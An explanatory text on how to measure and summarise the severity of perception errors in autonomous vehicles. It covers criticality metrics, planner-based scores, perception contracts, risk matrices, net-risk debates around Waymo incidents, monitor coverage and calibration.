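Time to collision is defined only if the paths meet, so it does not cover near misses. Gamerdinger and colleagues therefore calculate a second score from the time and distance of the closest approach and a third for vehicles coming from behind, and use the highest of the three. Pedestrians and cyclists can change direction suddenly, so the metric gives them the maximum criticality of 1 if they are closer than the distance they could cover in four seconds, which is 12 metres for the cyclist.

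This metric partly corrects the group's earlier one. Gamerdinger and colleagues object that the earlier metric's factors for delay and collision largely measure the same thing, and that its safe distances are not the best guide in critical situations. The new metric also scores lane detection, because a missed car in the next lane is more dangerous if the vehicle has misjudged where its own lane ends.

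Researchers have not yet agreed on how to recognise a critical object. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) offers what it calls the first dataset that labels how necessary it is to perceive each object, taking the object's motion into account. Researchers could use these labels to test criticality formulas against a common reference.

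*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) uses separate measures for missed objects and false detections, both in physical units, because the two errors have different consequences. A real cyclist and a phantom can both be two seconds away, but missing the cyclist may injure somebody, while reacting to the phantom only makes the vehicle brake unnecessarily.

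For a missed object, they calculate how hard the vehicle would have to brake to avoid it. If the object moves at a constant speed, their equations reduce to

braking = v² / (2(s − v · t))

where v is the closing speed, s is the distance and t is the reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. The score for the miss is the highest value reached while the object stays undetected, up to a limit of 10 m/s², which is about as hard as a car can brake.

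| Missed object | Braking needed now | Braking needed if the miss lasts another second |
|---|---|---|
| Parked car, 80 metres ahead | 0.4 m/s² | 0.5 m/s² |
| Cyclist, 10 metres ahead | 1.5 m/s² | 3.6 m/s² |

This measure separates the two misses better than weighted recall does, and it shows how quickly missing the cyclist becomes dangerous. If that miss lasted half a second longer, the cyclist's figure would exceed the limit. The car parked at the kerb still gets a score because the braking formula does not include sideways position. Kaul and colleagues first filter out objects that the vehicle could not hit within five seconds under moderate acceleration, but the filter does not account for lanes, so it would not remove the parked car.

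One way to measure the severity of a phantom, an object that is reported but doesn't exist, is to multiply the average braking it would call for by how long it lasts, which gives a loss of speed. In one recording, a tracking program reported a phantom 20 to 25 metres ahead for 19 seconds. The braking needed was mild, never more than 1.6 m/s², but the total loss of speed was 7.2 m/s for a car travelling at about 8 m/s.

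This total can be too high because the program averages braking only over the images that call for it but multiplies by the phantom's full duration. For example, a phantom that lasts ten seconds and calls for braking of 1 m/s² during two of those seconds would score 10 m/s instead of 2 m/s.

Between 65% and 93% of errors on nuScenes and a second dataset, Argoverse 2, fell below the thresholds that Kaul and colleagues set for a critical error. If those thresholds are reasonable, most of the errors in a plain count are harmless. They recommend using their measures to find the errors most worth examining, but say the measures do not replace closed-loop tests, in which the detector's outputs steer the vehicle.

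A detector can also find an object but put it in the wrong place, and overlap is a poor measure of how serious that error is. If the box around a 12-metre lorry is a metre too short, the overlap is still 0.92, even though the van may hit the part left out. Shifting the box around a half-metre-wide pedestrian 25 centimetres to one side reduces the overlap to 0.33, which many benchmarks would count as a miss. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) proposes measuring the distance between the corners of the boxes instead, and counting only visible objects that affect the vehicle's plans. The score in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) also uses simple geometry and, according to Kaul and colleagues, depends on whether the predicted box completely covers the real object as seen from the vehicle and from above.

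### Can grades of harm be averaged?

All these metrics contain numbers that somebody chose: the limits D, R and T, the steepness of a curve, and the threshold for a critical error. Ceccarelli and Montecchi accept this and say that the intended use should determine the settings, since a detector good enough for a quiet motorway may not be good enough for a city. Ordinary recall also reflects a choice, and a worse one, because it gives a parked car and a cyclist the same weight. A developer can calculate the score under many settings, as Ceccarelli and Montecchi did, and check whether the conclusion still holds.

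A more serious problem with the four factors of Volk and colleagues is that minor injury, serious injury and death form an ordinal scale, so their order is known but the distances between them are not. They explain that they spread the middle values over the range from 0 to 1 and avoided stricter values because the final score would drop too fast. No property of injuries justifies setting a serious one at exactly 0.5.

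The choice of severity measure can determine which detector looks better. For example, detector C might make two critical errors, one with little effect and one that would probably kill someone, while both of detector D's errors risk serious injury.

| Value for serious injury | Average for C | Average for D | Better detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.9 + 0)/2 = 0.45 | (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.50 | D |
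| 0.4 | (0.9 + 0)/2 = 0.45 | (0.4 + 0.4)/2 = 0.40 | C |

Both values keep the four grades in the right order, so the order alone doesn't determine which detector is better. Volk and colleagues take the worst grade in each image, which is valid because it requires only an order. But they also multiply by the factor and combine the results over many images, which requires more than an order.

Measured probabilities of injury are a better basis. A 10% chance of death is twice a 5% chance, and averaging such figures gives an expected number of deaths. Gamerdinger and colleagues use a formula that other researchers fitted to data on pedestrian accidents. With V for the vehicle's speed and A for the pedestrian's age,

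odds of death = e^(−8.0941 + 0.0012V² + 0.0525A)

According to one formula, a collision at 50 km/h would kill about 3% of 30-year-olds and 29% of 80-year-olds. A similar formula gives the chance of death or serious injury as 75% for 30-year-olds and 93% for 80-year-olds.

Gamerdinger and colleagues then convert these probabilities back into a severity score between 0 and 1, with bands for their safety levels. The 30-year-old gets 0.60 and the 80-year-old 0.74, although the older person is ten times as likely to die. The researchers multiply severity by criticality and count the worst miss 16 times and the second worst 4 times. A formula based on accident data is better than grades set by hand, but the bands and weights still involve much of the same judgement.

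Even when severity is measured in physical units, the severities of separate errors cannot simply be added. Braking at 4 m/s² is twice as strong as braking at 2 m/s², but two errors that each require the weaker braking are not equivalent to one that requires the stronger. The safest way to report severity grades is to count the errors in each grade separately. The aviation scale sets a separate probability limit for each grade of failure condition, so nobody has to decide how many minor conditions equal a catastrophic one.

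### Planning KL-divergence

A formula based on distance and speed cannot capture everything that makes an error severe. A phantom pedestrian on the pavement may change nothing while the van waits at a red light, but may make it brake once the light turns green. In *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) measure severity using a planner, the part of a driving system that decides where the vehicle should go next.

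The planner is a neural network trained on about 1.2 million recorded vehicle paths from nuScenes. Its inputs are a map and the objects detected over the past two seconds. For each quarter-second of the next four seconds, it predicts the probability that the vehicle will be in each cell of a grid. The cells are 30 centimetres wide, and the grid reaches 60 metres ahead.

Philion and colleagues run this planner twice on the same scene, once with the true objects and once with the detector's objects. They compare the two sets of probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If P(x) is the probability of cell x with the true objects and Q(x) is the probability with the detected ones,

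KL divergence = Σₓ P(x) · ln(P(x)/Q(x))

Planning KL-divergence (PKL) is the sum of these values over the future time steps. A perfect detector scores 0, and higher scores are worse.

A simplified version of the van example has two cells, one behind the cyclist and one where the cyclist is now. All the probabilities are invented. Given the true objects, the planner assigns a probability of 0.9 to the first cell and 0.1 to the second.

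| Error | Probability of staying behind | Probability of driving on | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Parked car missed | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| Cyclist missed | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.76 |

Missing the cyclist scores almost 900 times as high as missing the parked car because the planner would have driven differently if it had detected the cyclist. The difference in scores comes from this change in driving, so no one had to give the cyclist a weight.

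When Philion and colleagues removed objects from real scenes, PKL rose more for nearby and fast-moving vehicles than for distant and slow ones, while the standard nuScenes score hardly changed. The worst error they found in a leading detector of the time was a false detection directly ahead, which made a truck appear to be moving backwards and led the planner to predict a stop.

They then asked people on a crowdsourcing site which of two sets of errors was more dangerous, using 75 scenes in which PKL and the nuScenes score disagreed. Of the 730 responses, 79% agreed with PKL. This is evidence that PKL fits common intuition about danger, though some comments suggested that some respondents had not understood the task. Agreement with intuition is also weaker evidence that PKL measures danger than a link to collisions would be.

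Later work by Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024), in *Object criticality for safer navigation*, shows how far PKL can depart from average precision. They compared two detectors on ten nuScenes scenes:

| Detector | Average precision | Median PKL | Mean PKL |
|---|---|---|---|
| REG | 0.45 | 22.7 | 79.0 |
| FCOS3D | 0.32 | 0.99 | 4.1 |

REG scores better on average precision but much worse on PKL. Ceccarelli and Montecchi explain that average precision depends on detecting and classifying objects, while the planner also uses their size, direction and speed.

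They also tested whether their weights could help the planner. Discarding detections with a low weight reduced REG's mean PKL from 79 to 44. Keeping every detection with a high weight, however unsure the detector was, raised it from 79 to 81. The additional detections included many phantoms, but in one scene they included a real bus that REG would otherwise have discarded, and the planned path became safer.

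Ceccarelli and Montecchi point out that planning KL-divergence (PKL) measures the distance from the path planned with perfect information, which is not the same as danger. Suppose a van stops on an empty road because it detects a cyclist who isn't there. If the planner gives driving on a probability of 0.9 without the false detection and 0.1 with it, the divergence is 1.76. Missing a real cyclist, which is more dangerous, gets the same score if it raises the probability of driving on from 0.1 to 0.9.

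*Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving* (2022) avoids the KL divergence because that measure assumes real randomness in the controller or the data. A planner that always chooses one path gives that path a probability of 1 and every other path 0. If an error changes the path, the formula divides by zero and the score is infinite, whether the path shifts by 30 centimetres or 30 metres.

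The score also depends on the planner. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), which proposes another metric of this kind, acknowledges that the same detections can score differently with a different planner. It recommends comparing only scores from the same planner and does not consider the dependence a drawback in every case. That position is reasonable for a company choosing a detector for its own van, since its own planner is the one that matters. But a regulator cannot use the scores to compare vans from two companies.

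A planner can also be wrong. If it ignores cyclists, a detector's failure to spot one does not change the plan, so the error scores 0. Philion and colleagues also assume that other road users do not react to the vehicle during the four seconds. They do not claim that their planner is perfect, and the position it rated most likely was on average 1.27 metres from where the vehicle actually went. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* replies that developers must verify a planner on benchmarks, in simulation or on the road before they use it to judge a detector. Verification makes a gross mistake such as ignoring cyclists unlikely, but the score still does not reflect dangers that the planner overlooks.

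### Errors that a controller can absorb

A perception contract sets a limit on errors instead of scoring them. It defines which outputs are acceptable in each situation, given how the vehicle's controller would respond to them. Suppose a van needs 12 metres to stop, and its controller brakes as soon as the reported distance to the car ahead is 20 metres or less. Overestimating the distance by up to 8 metres is harmless, because the van still starts braking with at least 12 metres left, but overestimating it by 9 can cause a crash. If the controller braked at 30 metres instead, an overestimate of up to 18 metres would be harmless.

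Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, give the formal definition. Let x be the true state of the vehicle and its surroundings, and let M(x) be the set of outputs that the contract allows in that state. The contract has to meet two conditions for every state x in a chosen safe set:

- Conformance: in all the weather and light that the contract covers, the detector's output lies in M(x).
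- Correctness: whichever output in M(x) the controller receives, its response keeps the vehicle in the safe set.

If both conditions hold, the vehicle stays safe even though its detector makes errors. Engineers can check the second condition by analysing the controller and the vehicle's motion. They can check the first only against data, because it concerns how a neural network behaves in every kind of weather.

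On the road, the vehicle has no access to its true state, so it cannot look up M(x). Miao and colleagues instead use the contract to work out which true states could have produced the detector's output, then pass the riskiest one to the controller. If the van's detector reports 25 metres and may be 8 metres too high, the true distance could be as short as 17 metres, so the controller acts on 17 and brakes.

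Miao and colleagues tested this correction in simulation and published the results in September 2026. A car with adaptive cruise control had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. It used two neural networks, one to find the vehicle and one to find the lane. The researchers combined three tracks, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers to get 54 scenarios. They made five of the kinds of weather extreme, with different amounts of fog and rain.

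With perfect information, the car completed all 54 scenarios safely. With the neural networks, it safely completed only the nine in clear weather and hit the other vehicle or left its lane in the other 45. The correction made 33 of these 45 (73%) safe. The correction added an average of 2.8% to the driving time compared with perfect information, so it did not make the car safe by slowing it drastically.

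In the 12 remaining scenarios, the true state was sometimes outside the range that the contract had predicted. Miao and colleagues had trained another neural network on about 5,000 examples to estimate this range, rather than deriving it mathematically. On test data, the range included the true state 91.2% of the time. Their proof of safety requires 100%, which they acknowledge no method based on data can guarantee. They also relied on judgement when they chose the weights for the riskiest state by trial and error.

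The results differ sharply between the steering controllers:

| Steering controller | Unsafe without correction | Made safe by the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit | 15 | 6 |
| Stanley | 15 | 12 |
| Simplified kinematic | 15 | 15 |

The neural networks, tracks and weather were the same in each row. The results may differ because each controller steers the car into slightly different positions, some of which were rare in the examples used to learn the contract. A company that changes its steering software may therefore have to measure the contract again, even if it doesn't change the detector.

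## How are frequency and severity combined, and what does a single figure hide?

To rate a whole component, analysts usually multiply frequency by severity for each kind of error, as Lundteigen does for a single event, and add up the results. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, uses this sum as its main definition of risk. For a learned component it gives

expected severity = Σᵢ pᵢ · sᵢ

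where pᵢ is the probability of an error of type i in an hour of driving and sᵢ is its severity. Because nobody can meaningfully average grades of injury, the examples below measure severity in days lost to injury.

### Two vans with the same score

Suppose van X often brakes hard for objects that don't exist. In 1,000 hours, this injures 100 people, who each need one day to recover. Van Y makes only one harmful error in the same time, hitting a pedestrian who needs 100 days to recover. These numbers are invented and far too high for a real van.

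van X: 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 days lost per hour

van Y: 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 days lost per hour

Over the 1,000 hours, both vans score 100, and for some purposes they are equivalent. A company that runs 1,000 vans of either type for 1,000 hours each should expect to cause about 100,000 lost days. If the errors are independent, the total will typically vary by 0.3% for type X and 3% for type Y, so an insurer that pays by the day has little reason to prefer one to the other. The people on the street might care more, because type X would cost 100,000 of them a day each, while type Y would cost 1,000 of them more than three months each.

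The score also hides how much evidence supports it. If the counts come from a single 1,000-hour test, the 95% interval for van X's expected severity runs from about 81 to 122 days. For van Y, whose score depends on one error, the interval runs from about 2.5 to 557 days.

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) calls it misleading to define risk as probability times consequence, because this equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. It defines risk as a list of triplets, each consisting of a scenario, its probability and the damage it would do. The list also needs a last entry for scenarios nobody has thought of, and the analyst has to estimate its probability too. *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 2025) also describes risk by the probability distribution of the outcomes. Full lists are hard to compare, so analysts have devised several ways to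 condense them.

### The risk matrix

A risk matrix sorts frequency and severity into a few bands each and assigns a priority to every combination. This one is for errors in 1,000 hours:

| Errors | Up to 3 days lost per error | Over 3 and up to 30 days | Over 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 30 | Medium | High | High |
| Over 3 and up to 30 | Low | Medium | High |
| Up to 3 | Low | Low | Medium |

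Van X belongs in the top left cell and van Y in the bottom right. Both cells are rated "medium", so a report that gives only the rating again hides the difference between the vans.

The bands also discard information that the expected severity keeps. If one van makes 40 errors that each cause half a lost day, the total is 20 lost days. If another makes 1,000 errors that each cause three lost days, the total is 3,000. Both vans are in the top left cell, which is rated "medium". A third van that makes three errors, each causing 30 lost days, is rated "low", although its total of 90 lost days is more than four times the first van's.

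Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed mathematically that such faults are common. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. When frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, decisions based on the matrix can be worse than random ones. Safety engineers aim for this same pattern, since they work hardest to make the most severe failures rare.

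Cox recommends using matrices with caution, while *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) discusses 24 problems with them, including arithmetic on ranks, and argues for replacing them with fully quantitative methods. If a team has measured how often its detector errs and how much harm each error does, it has no good reason to put those numbers into bands. A matrix is easier to defend in an early hazard analysis, when the team has only rough guesses, provided the team reports the cell as well as the rating.

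### How often harm exceeds each size

An exceedance curve keeps much more of the information in the list of scenarios than a single figure does. Kaplan and Garrick order the scenarios by severity and add up their probabilities, starting from the most severe. For any amount of damage, the curve gives the probability of at least that much. The same method works with counts of errors.

A third van, Z, makes an average of 60 errors per 1,000 hours that each lead to one lost day, 3 that each lead to ten and 0.1 that each lead to 100. Its expected severity is 60 + 30 + 10 = 100, the same as for the other two.

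| Severity of at least | Van X | Van Y | Van Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 100 errors | 1 error | 63.1 errors |
| 10 days | 0 | 1 | 3.1 |
| 100 days | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

The expected severity is the area under the curve. For van Z, that is 63.1 × 1 + 3.1 × 9 + 0.1 × 90 = 100. A reader given only this total cannot reconstruct the curve, because countless other curves have the same area.

The best-known version is the FN curve, which plots the probability of at least N deaths. According to TU Delft, nuclear engineers introduced it in the 1960s, and many industries now use it to display risks and set limits. A limit is a line that the curve must stay below.

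Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, object that such lines can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent conclusions. Suppose a regulator allows at most 100/s errors of severity s or more in 1,000 hours. A van with 90 errors of one day, 9 of ten days and 1 of 100 days meets the limit at every severity, with an expected total severity of 280 days. A van with two errors of 60 days has an expected total of only 120 days, but it fails because the limit for errors of that severity is 1.67.

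Evans and Verlander prefer to minimise expected disutility, a weighted average of harm. Disutility need not be proportional to days lost, so somebody who thinks one loss of 100 days is worse than 100 losses of one day can give the 100-day loss a weight of 250, and van Y will then score worse than van X. This makes decisions consistent, but the score depends on the weight, which readers cannot tell from the score alone. A developer could publish the curve and let others apply their own weights.

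The curve also leaves out information. Kaplan and Garrick point out that only a family of curves can show how uncertain the probabilities are. Van Y's curve, for instance, would be a wide band. They also note that damage can have several dimensions, such as lives and property, in which case the curve becomes a surface.

### The worst few per cent

Some analysts want a single number that concentrates on severe outcomes, and finance has two. *Summarizing Risk Using Risk Measures and Risk Indices* (MacKenzie, 2015) gives value at risk, the amount a portfolio could lose at a specified probability level, as a well-known example of a risk index. The other, conditional value at risk, is the mean loss in the worst few per cent of cases.

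For the two vans, each case can be an hour of driving. If no hour contains more than one error, van X has 100 hours with a loss of 1 and 900 with none, while van Y has one hour with a loss of 100 and 999 with none. The worst 1% of cases are the worst ten hours, so van Y's conditional value at risk is 100/10 = 10.

| Share of hours | Van X, mean loss | Van Y, mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 0.1% (1 hour) | 1 | 100 |
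| Worst 1% (10 hours) | 1 | 10 |
| Worst 5% (50 hours) | 1 | 2 |
| Worst 10% (100 hours) | 1 | 1 |
| All hours | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The measure separates the vans, but by how much depends entirely on the chosen share. At 10% the difference is gone.

Plain value at risk does worse. At the 1% level, it is the smallest loss that a van exceeds in no more than 1% of hours. Van Y causes no loss in 99.9% of hours, so its value at risk is zero. Van X's is 1, so this measure makes van Y look safer, even though van Y's errors put someone in bed for 100 days.

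The result also depends on the length of the periods considered. If errors occur independently at a constant rate, the worst 5% of 1,000-hour periods, rather than single hours, would average about 121 lost days for van X and about 347 for van Y.

Conditional value at risk is also hard to estimate, because it uses only a small part of the data. Van Y has a 37% chance of completing a 1,000-hour test without a harmful error, and the measure would then be zero at every level. A developer who reports it should therefore state how many errors the estimate is based on.

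### Datasets that state the harm

All these summaries require a record of severity along with the errors, and few public datasets exist for safety-critical systems. In 2025 the National Academies proposed creating datasets that divide a task into scenarios, state how severe the harm in each could be, and include a range of probability distributions over the scenarios. Developers would have to train a component whose risk, the product of harm and probability, stays below a set tolerance under every distribution.

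The delivery van's detector, for example, missed 1% of pedestrians by day and 21% at dusk in the earlier counts. Suppose a miss results in an average of one lost day in daylight and three at dusk, when the van brakes later, and the tolerance is 100 lost days per 1,000 pedestrians.

with 10% of pedestrians at dusk: 900 × 0.01 × 1 + 100 × 0.21 × 3 = 72

with 50% at dusk: 500 × 0.01 × 1 + 500 × 0.21 × 3 = 320

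The detector passes on the first distribution and fails on the second. The risk rises linearly with the share of pedestrians at dusk, so testers need to check only the two ends of the range. To pass at both, the detector would have to miss no more than 6.3% of pedestrians at dusk.

The proposal handles changes in the operational profile well because the developer has to meet the tolerance across a stated range instead of on one test set. However, the National Academies warn that a model built to cope with every distribution may be extremely conservative and perform poorly, and they suggest research on models that adapt as conditions change. Another drawback is that risk, calculated as a product, is the same for van X and van Y. If the dataset included severities, though, anyone could draw the exceedance curve from the same results.

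The National Academies want such datasets for five types of component, including ones that recognise unfamiliar inputs and ones that learn by trial and error. They list this as a research gap and do not say in the proposal who would decide how severe each harm is.

### Is less harm in total enough?

Even with a perfect measurement of total harm, people would disagree about how to use it. One side compares the total with that of human drivers. In 2017, a German government ethics commission wrote that licensing automated vehicles is justifiable only if they promise to reduce harm, which it called a positive balance of risks. A 2017 report by Kalra and Groves popularised the idea that being 10% better than human drivers is enough. Their argument has force because, if human drivers kill 1,000 people a year and a vehicle that is 10% safer could replace them all, each year spent waiting for a better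 one leads to 100 avoidable deaths.

Koopman and Widen describe both positions in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, the opening paper of the journal issue introduced by the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Editorial to the 2024 Winter Issue* (2024). They accept that a positive balance of risks is necessary but deny that it is sufficient.

Koopman and Widen argue that comparisons of death rates can mislead when they ignore the type of road or the car's equipment. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times higher on the most dangerous type of road than on the safest, so a comparison that ignores road type could make one ordinary driver look five times safer than another. For equipment, suppose that 100 people die in older cars, automatic emergency braking would cut this to 80, and adding a computer driver raises it to 90. The maker can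 advertise a 10% improvement even though the computer driver added 10 deaths. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. In one analysis they cite, early adopters of an automation feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than off, but still did much better than the average American car.

Their other objections would remain even if the total were exactly right. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen imagine that total road deaths halve while pedestrian deaths double. With an invented split of the original deaths, that could look like this:

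| Deaths | Human drivers | Automated vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle occupants | 80 | 10 |
| Pedestrians | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 50 |

The 20 additional pedestrians are new victims who got no benefit from the technology that killed them. A defender of the net total can reply that keeping these vehicles off the road would save those 20 pedestrians but let 70 more occupants die. Koopman and Widen concede that avoiding such transfers may limit the safety benefit. But developers often have options besides releasing the vehicle or abandoning it. If the deaths follow a pattern that a reasonably cheap design change would remove, the lives saved elsewhere are a poor excuse for not making the change.

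Negligence is a separate objection. A court does not excuse a driver who runs a red light and kills someone, even if he has driven perfectly for 40 years, and Koopman and Widen want the same standard for a computer driver. So they treat safety as a set of constraints that a system has to satisfy, and limiting total harm is only one of them.

### School buses in Austin

American regulators already lean towards this approach. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) usually orders or negotiates recalls over specific dangerous behaviour and has not historically judged vehicles by their net risk.

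By January 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had received at least two dozen violations in Austin, Texas, for passing school buses loading or unloading children, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Waymo said that none of these events had involved a collision and that it was confident it outperformed human drivers around school buses. It added that human drivers in the district had once committed more than 10,000 such violations a year. Neither count is a rate, because neither accounts for how often the robotaxis or human drivers encountered a stopped bus.

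The school district wanted the behaviour to stop, regardless of the comparison. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the district asked Waymo not to operate while school buses were running, and that it recorded further violations after a software recall in December 2025.

One of these cases does not fully fit either side's account. On 12 January a Waymo car stopped for a school bus with active signals. A remote assistant, prompted by the car's software, wrongly answered that it was not one, and the car drove on. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) adds that six vehicles, including the Waymo, passed the same bus.

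In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into the recall, which covers 2,895 vehicles according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) says the inquiry is examining whether the recall was effective. A lower injury rate elsewhere would not show whether the recall worked.

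Severity can be just as contentious. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, the company said its car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before impact. Using a model, it estimated that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour. A car at 6 miles per hour has less than a fifth of the energy it has at 14. But Waymo compared the two drivers in the same situation, so the estimate doesn't account for whether a careful person would have approached the school more slowly. NHTSA said it would examine how the vehicles are meant to behave near schools at drop-off time.

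### What should a developer report?

Those who accept net risk need one main figure from a developer, the total harm per mile compared with human drivers, together with its margin of error. Later evidence on crash rates takes this form. Koopman and Widen would ask for much more:

- the comparison with human drivers on similar roads, in similar weather and in similarly equipped vehicles
- the harm to each vulnerable group, such as pedestrians, children and road workers
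- at-fault crashes and all crashes, each against its own human baseline
- negligent behaviour, and what the developer has done about each known risk
- conformance with the industry's safety standards

Reporting all crashes matters because a robotaxi that brakes unpredictably may be hit from behind twice as often as a human driver without ever being legally at fault.

The longer report is better because a reader can calculate the total from the group figures, but not the group figures from the total. It also needs more data, because each group has fewer crashes than the whole population. If a developer checks 20 independent groups using a test with a 5% false alarm rate, there is a 64% chance of flagging at least one group even if nothing has changed. Such alarms are easier to interpret if the developer decides before collecting the data which groups to check and how large an increase would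 count, though this won't help a group that nobody thought to name.

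## How many dangerous errors are caught before they cause harm?

Many dangerous errors hurt nobody because something else stops them first. If the van's detector misses a man in the road but a radar unit triggers the brakes in time, he is unharmed. The errors that matter most are dangerous undetected errors, which could lead to harm and are not caught in time by a monitor or other safeguard. A monitor is hardware or software that watches the component, its inputs or the whole vehicle, and raises an alarm or intervenes when it finds a problem.

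### From diagnostic coverage to undetected errors

Hardware engineers already have a measure for this. Rausand, in *Reliability of Safety Systems*, a set of lecture slides, splits dangerous failures into those that automatic self-tests detect and those they do not. Diagnostic coverage is the detected share:

diagnostic coverage = rate of detected dangerous failures / rate of all dangerous failures

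For the relay that welds shut 2 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour, a self-test with 90% coverage would leave 2 × 10⁻⁷ undetected failures per hour. If technicians replaced the relay as soon as the self-test detected a failure, its probability of failure on demand would fall from about 1 in 114 to 1 in 1,140. ISO 13849-1, a standard for machine controls, grades coverage as low from 60%, medium from 90% and high from 99%, according to wenglor's glossary entry *DC*.

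The same reasoning gives a rate for a learned component:

dangerous undetected error rate = error rate × dangerous share of errors × undetected share of dangerous errors

Suppose the van's detector overlooks 1% of the people it meets, 5% of these misses are dangerous, and the monitor fails to catch 10% of the dangerous ones:

0.01 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.00005

That is 5 people in 100,000. If the van meets 40 people an hour, it makes one such error every 500 hours, a rate 200 times the SIL 1 limit.

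The formula is exact only if testers measure the monitor's 10% miss rate on dangerous errors. Because these are rare, testers may use errors of all kinds instead. Among 100,000 people, the detector makes 1,000 errors, and 50 are dangerous. Suppose 45 of those 50 involve people in dark coats at dusk, and the monitor misses them too because it uses the same camera. If it also misses 55 harmless errors, it catches 90% of all errors. But the true rate of dangerous undetected errors is 45 in 100,000, nine times the 5 in 100,000 that the formula gives.

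Rausand counts a layer of protection as independent only if engineers can show that no common cause could disable it together with another layer. This is hard to show for a neural network because all of a fixed network's errors are systematic, and systematic failures can generally affect several components at once, according to SINTEF's *PDS Method Handbook* (2010), a Norwegian guide to predicting the reliability of safety systems. SINTEF also warns that predicted hardware failure rates are often a tenth or less of those seen in operation, partly because the predictions overestimate diagnostic coverage. Even in an unbiased test, a monitor that misses 5 of 50 dangerous errors could have a true miss rate anywhere from 3% to 22%.

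### Calibration

The cheapest warning of an error is the component's own confidence score. A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that 80% of the boxes with a score of 0.8 contain a pedestrian. To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), testers sort the outputs into groups by score and average the gaps between score and reality, weighted by the size of each group:

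ECE = Σ (share of outputs in group) × |share correct − mean score|

| Mean score | Boxes | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| 0.75 | 300 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 0.55 | 100 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

For these invented counts, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.062, so the scores are about 6 percentage points too high on average.

A low ECE is weak evidence of safety. In the table, 788 of the 1,000 boxes are correct, so a detector that gave every box a score of 0.788 would have an ECE of zero, even though its scores could not distinguish correct boxes from incorrect ones. Underconfidence in some conditions can also cancel out overconfidence in others. If boxes with a score of 0.9 are correct 95% of the time by day and 70% at dusk, and a fifth of them come from dusk, then exactly 90% are correct overall, which matches the score. ECE also leaves out pedestrians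 the detector misses completely, because they have no box and therefore no score.

### Error against the share accepted

A developer can use the score as a safeguard by setting a threshold and rejecting every output below it. For a rejected image, the van might slow down or rely on another sensor. Plotting the error rate among accepted inputs against the share accepted shows how well this works. Here is an invented example with 1,000 images, 50 of which the model gets wrong:

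| Share accepted | Errors left | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 5% |
| 90% | 20 | 2.2% |
| 80% | 8 | 1% |
| 50% | 2 | 0.4% |

A score that perfectly separated errors from correct outputs would bring the error rate to zero when the van accepted 95% of images, while a score unrelated to errors would leave the rate at about 5% however many images the van rejected.

The remaining error rate means little without the share of inputs accepted, because a system that rejects every hard input can score almost perfectly and still be useless. For example, a van that accepts only empty streets at noon makes very few errors, but it can't deliver many parcels. The curve also counts all errors equally, so it doesn't show whether the two confident errors left at 50% are the dangerous ones. A separate curve for dangerous errors would show this.

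### Uncertainty wrappers

Researchers at Fraunhofer IESE, a German institute for software engineering, developed the uncertainty wrapper, which estimates a model's uncertainty without changing the model. It bases the estimate on conditions that affect the input, such as rain, darkness or a dirty lens. A decision tree divides these conditions into groups with similar error rates, using labelled data kept out of training. For each group, the wrapper reports a cautious upper bound on the error rate instead of the measured rate.

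For the van's earlier counts, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 1.7% by day and 29% at dusk. The wrapper also estimates the chance that the van has left its ODD, and assumes the worst if it has. If that chance is 2%, the total uncertainty at dusk is

1 − (1 − 0.29) × (1 − 0.02) = 0.30

The van could respond by driving more slowly at dusk. But like CUBICS, a wrapper can miss conditions that nobody listed, such as dark clothing.

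### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a range or set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Suppose the makers want a range for the distance to a pedestrian that is wrong at most 1% of the time. They take 999 labelled examples that they did not use in training, measure the network's error on each and sort the errors by size. For n examples and a tolerated error probability α, they choose the error in position

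k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

which is 990 here. If the 990th smallest error is 1.4 metres, an estimate of 25 metres becomes a range from 23.6 to 26.4 metres. The guarantee is

P(range contains the true distance) ≥ 1 − α

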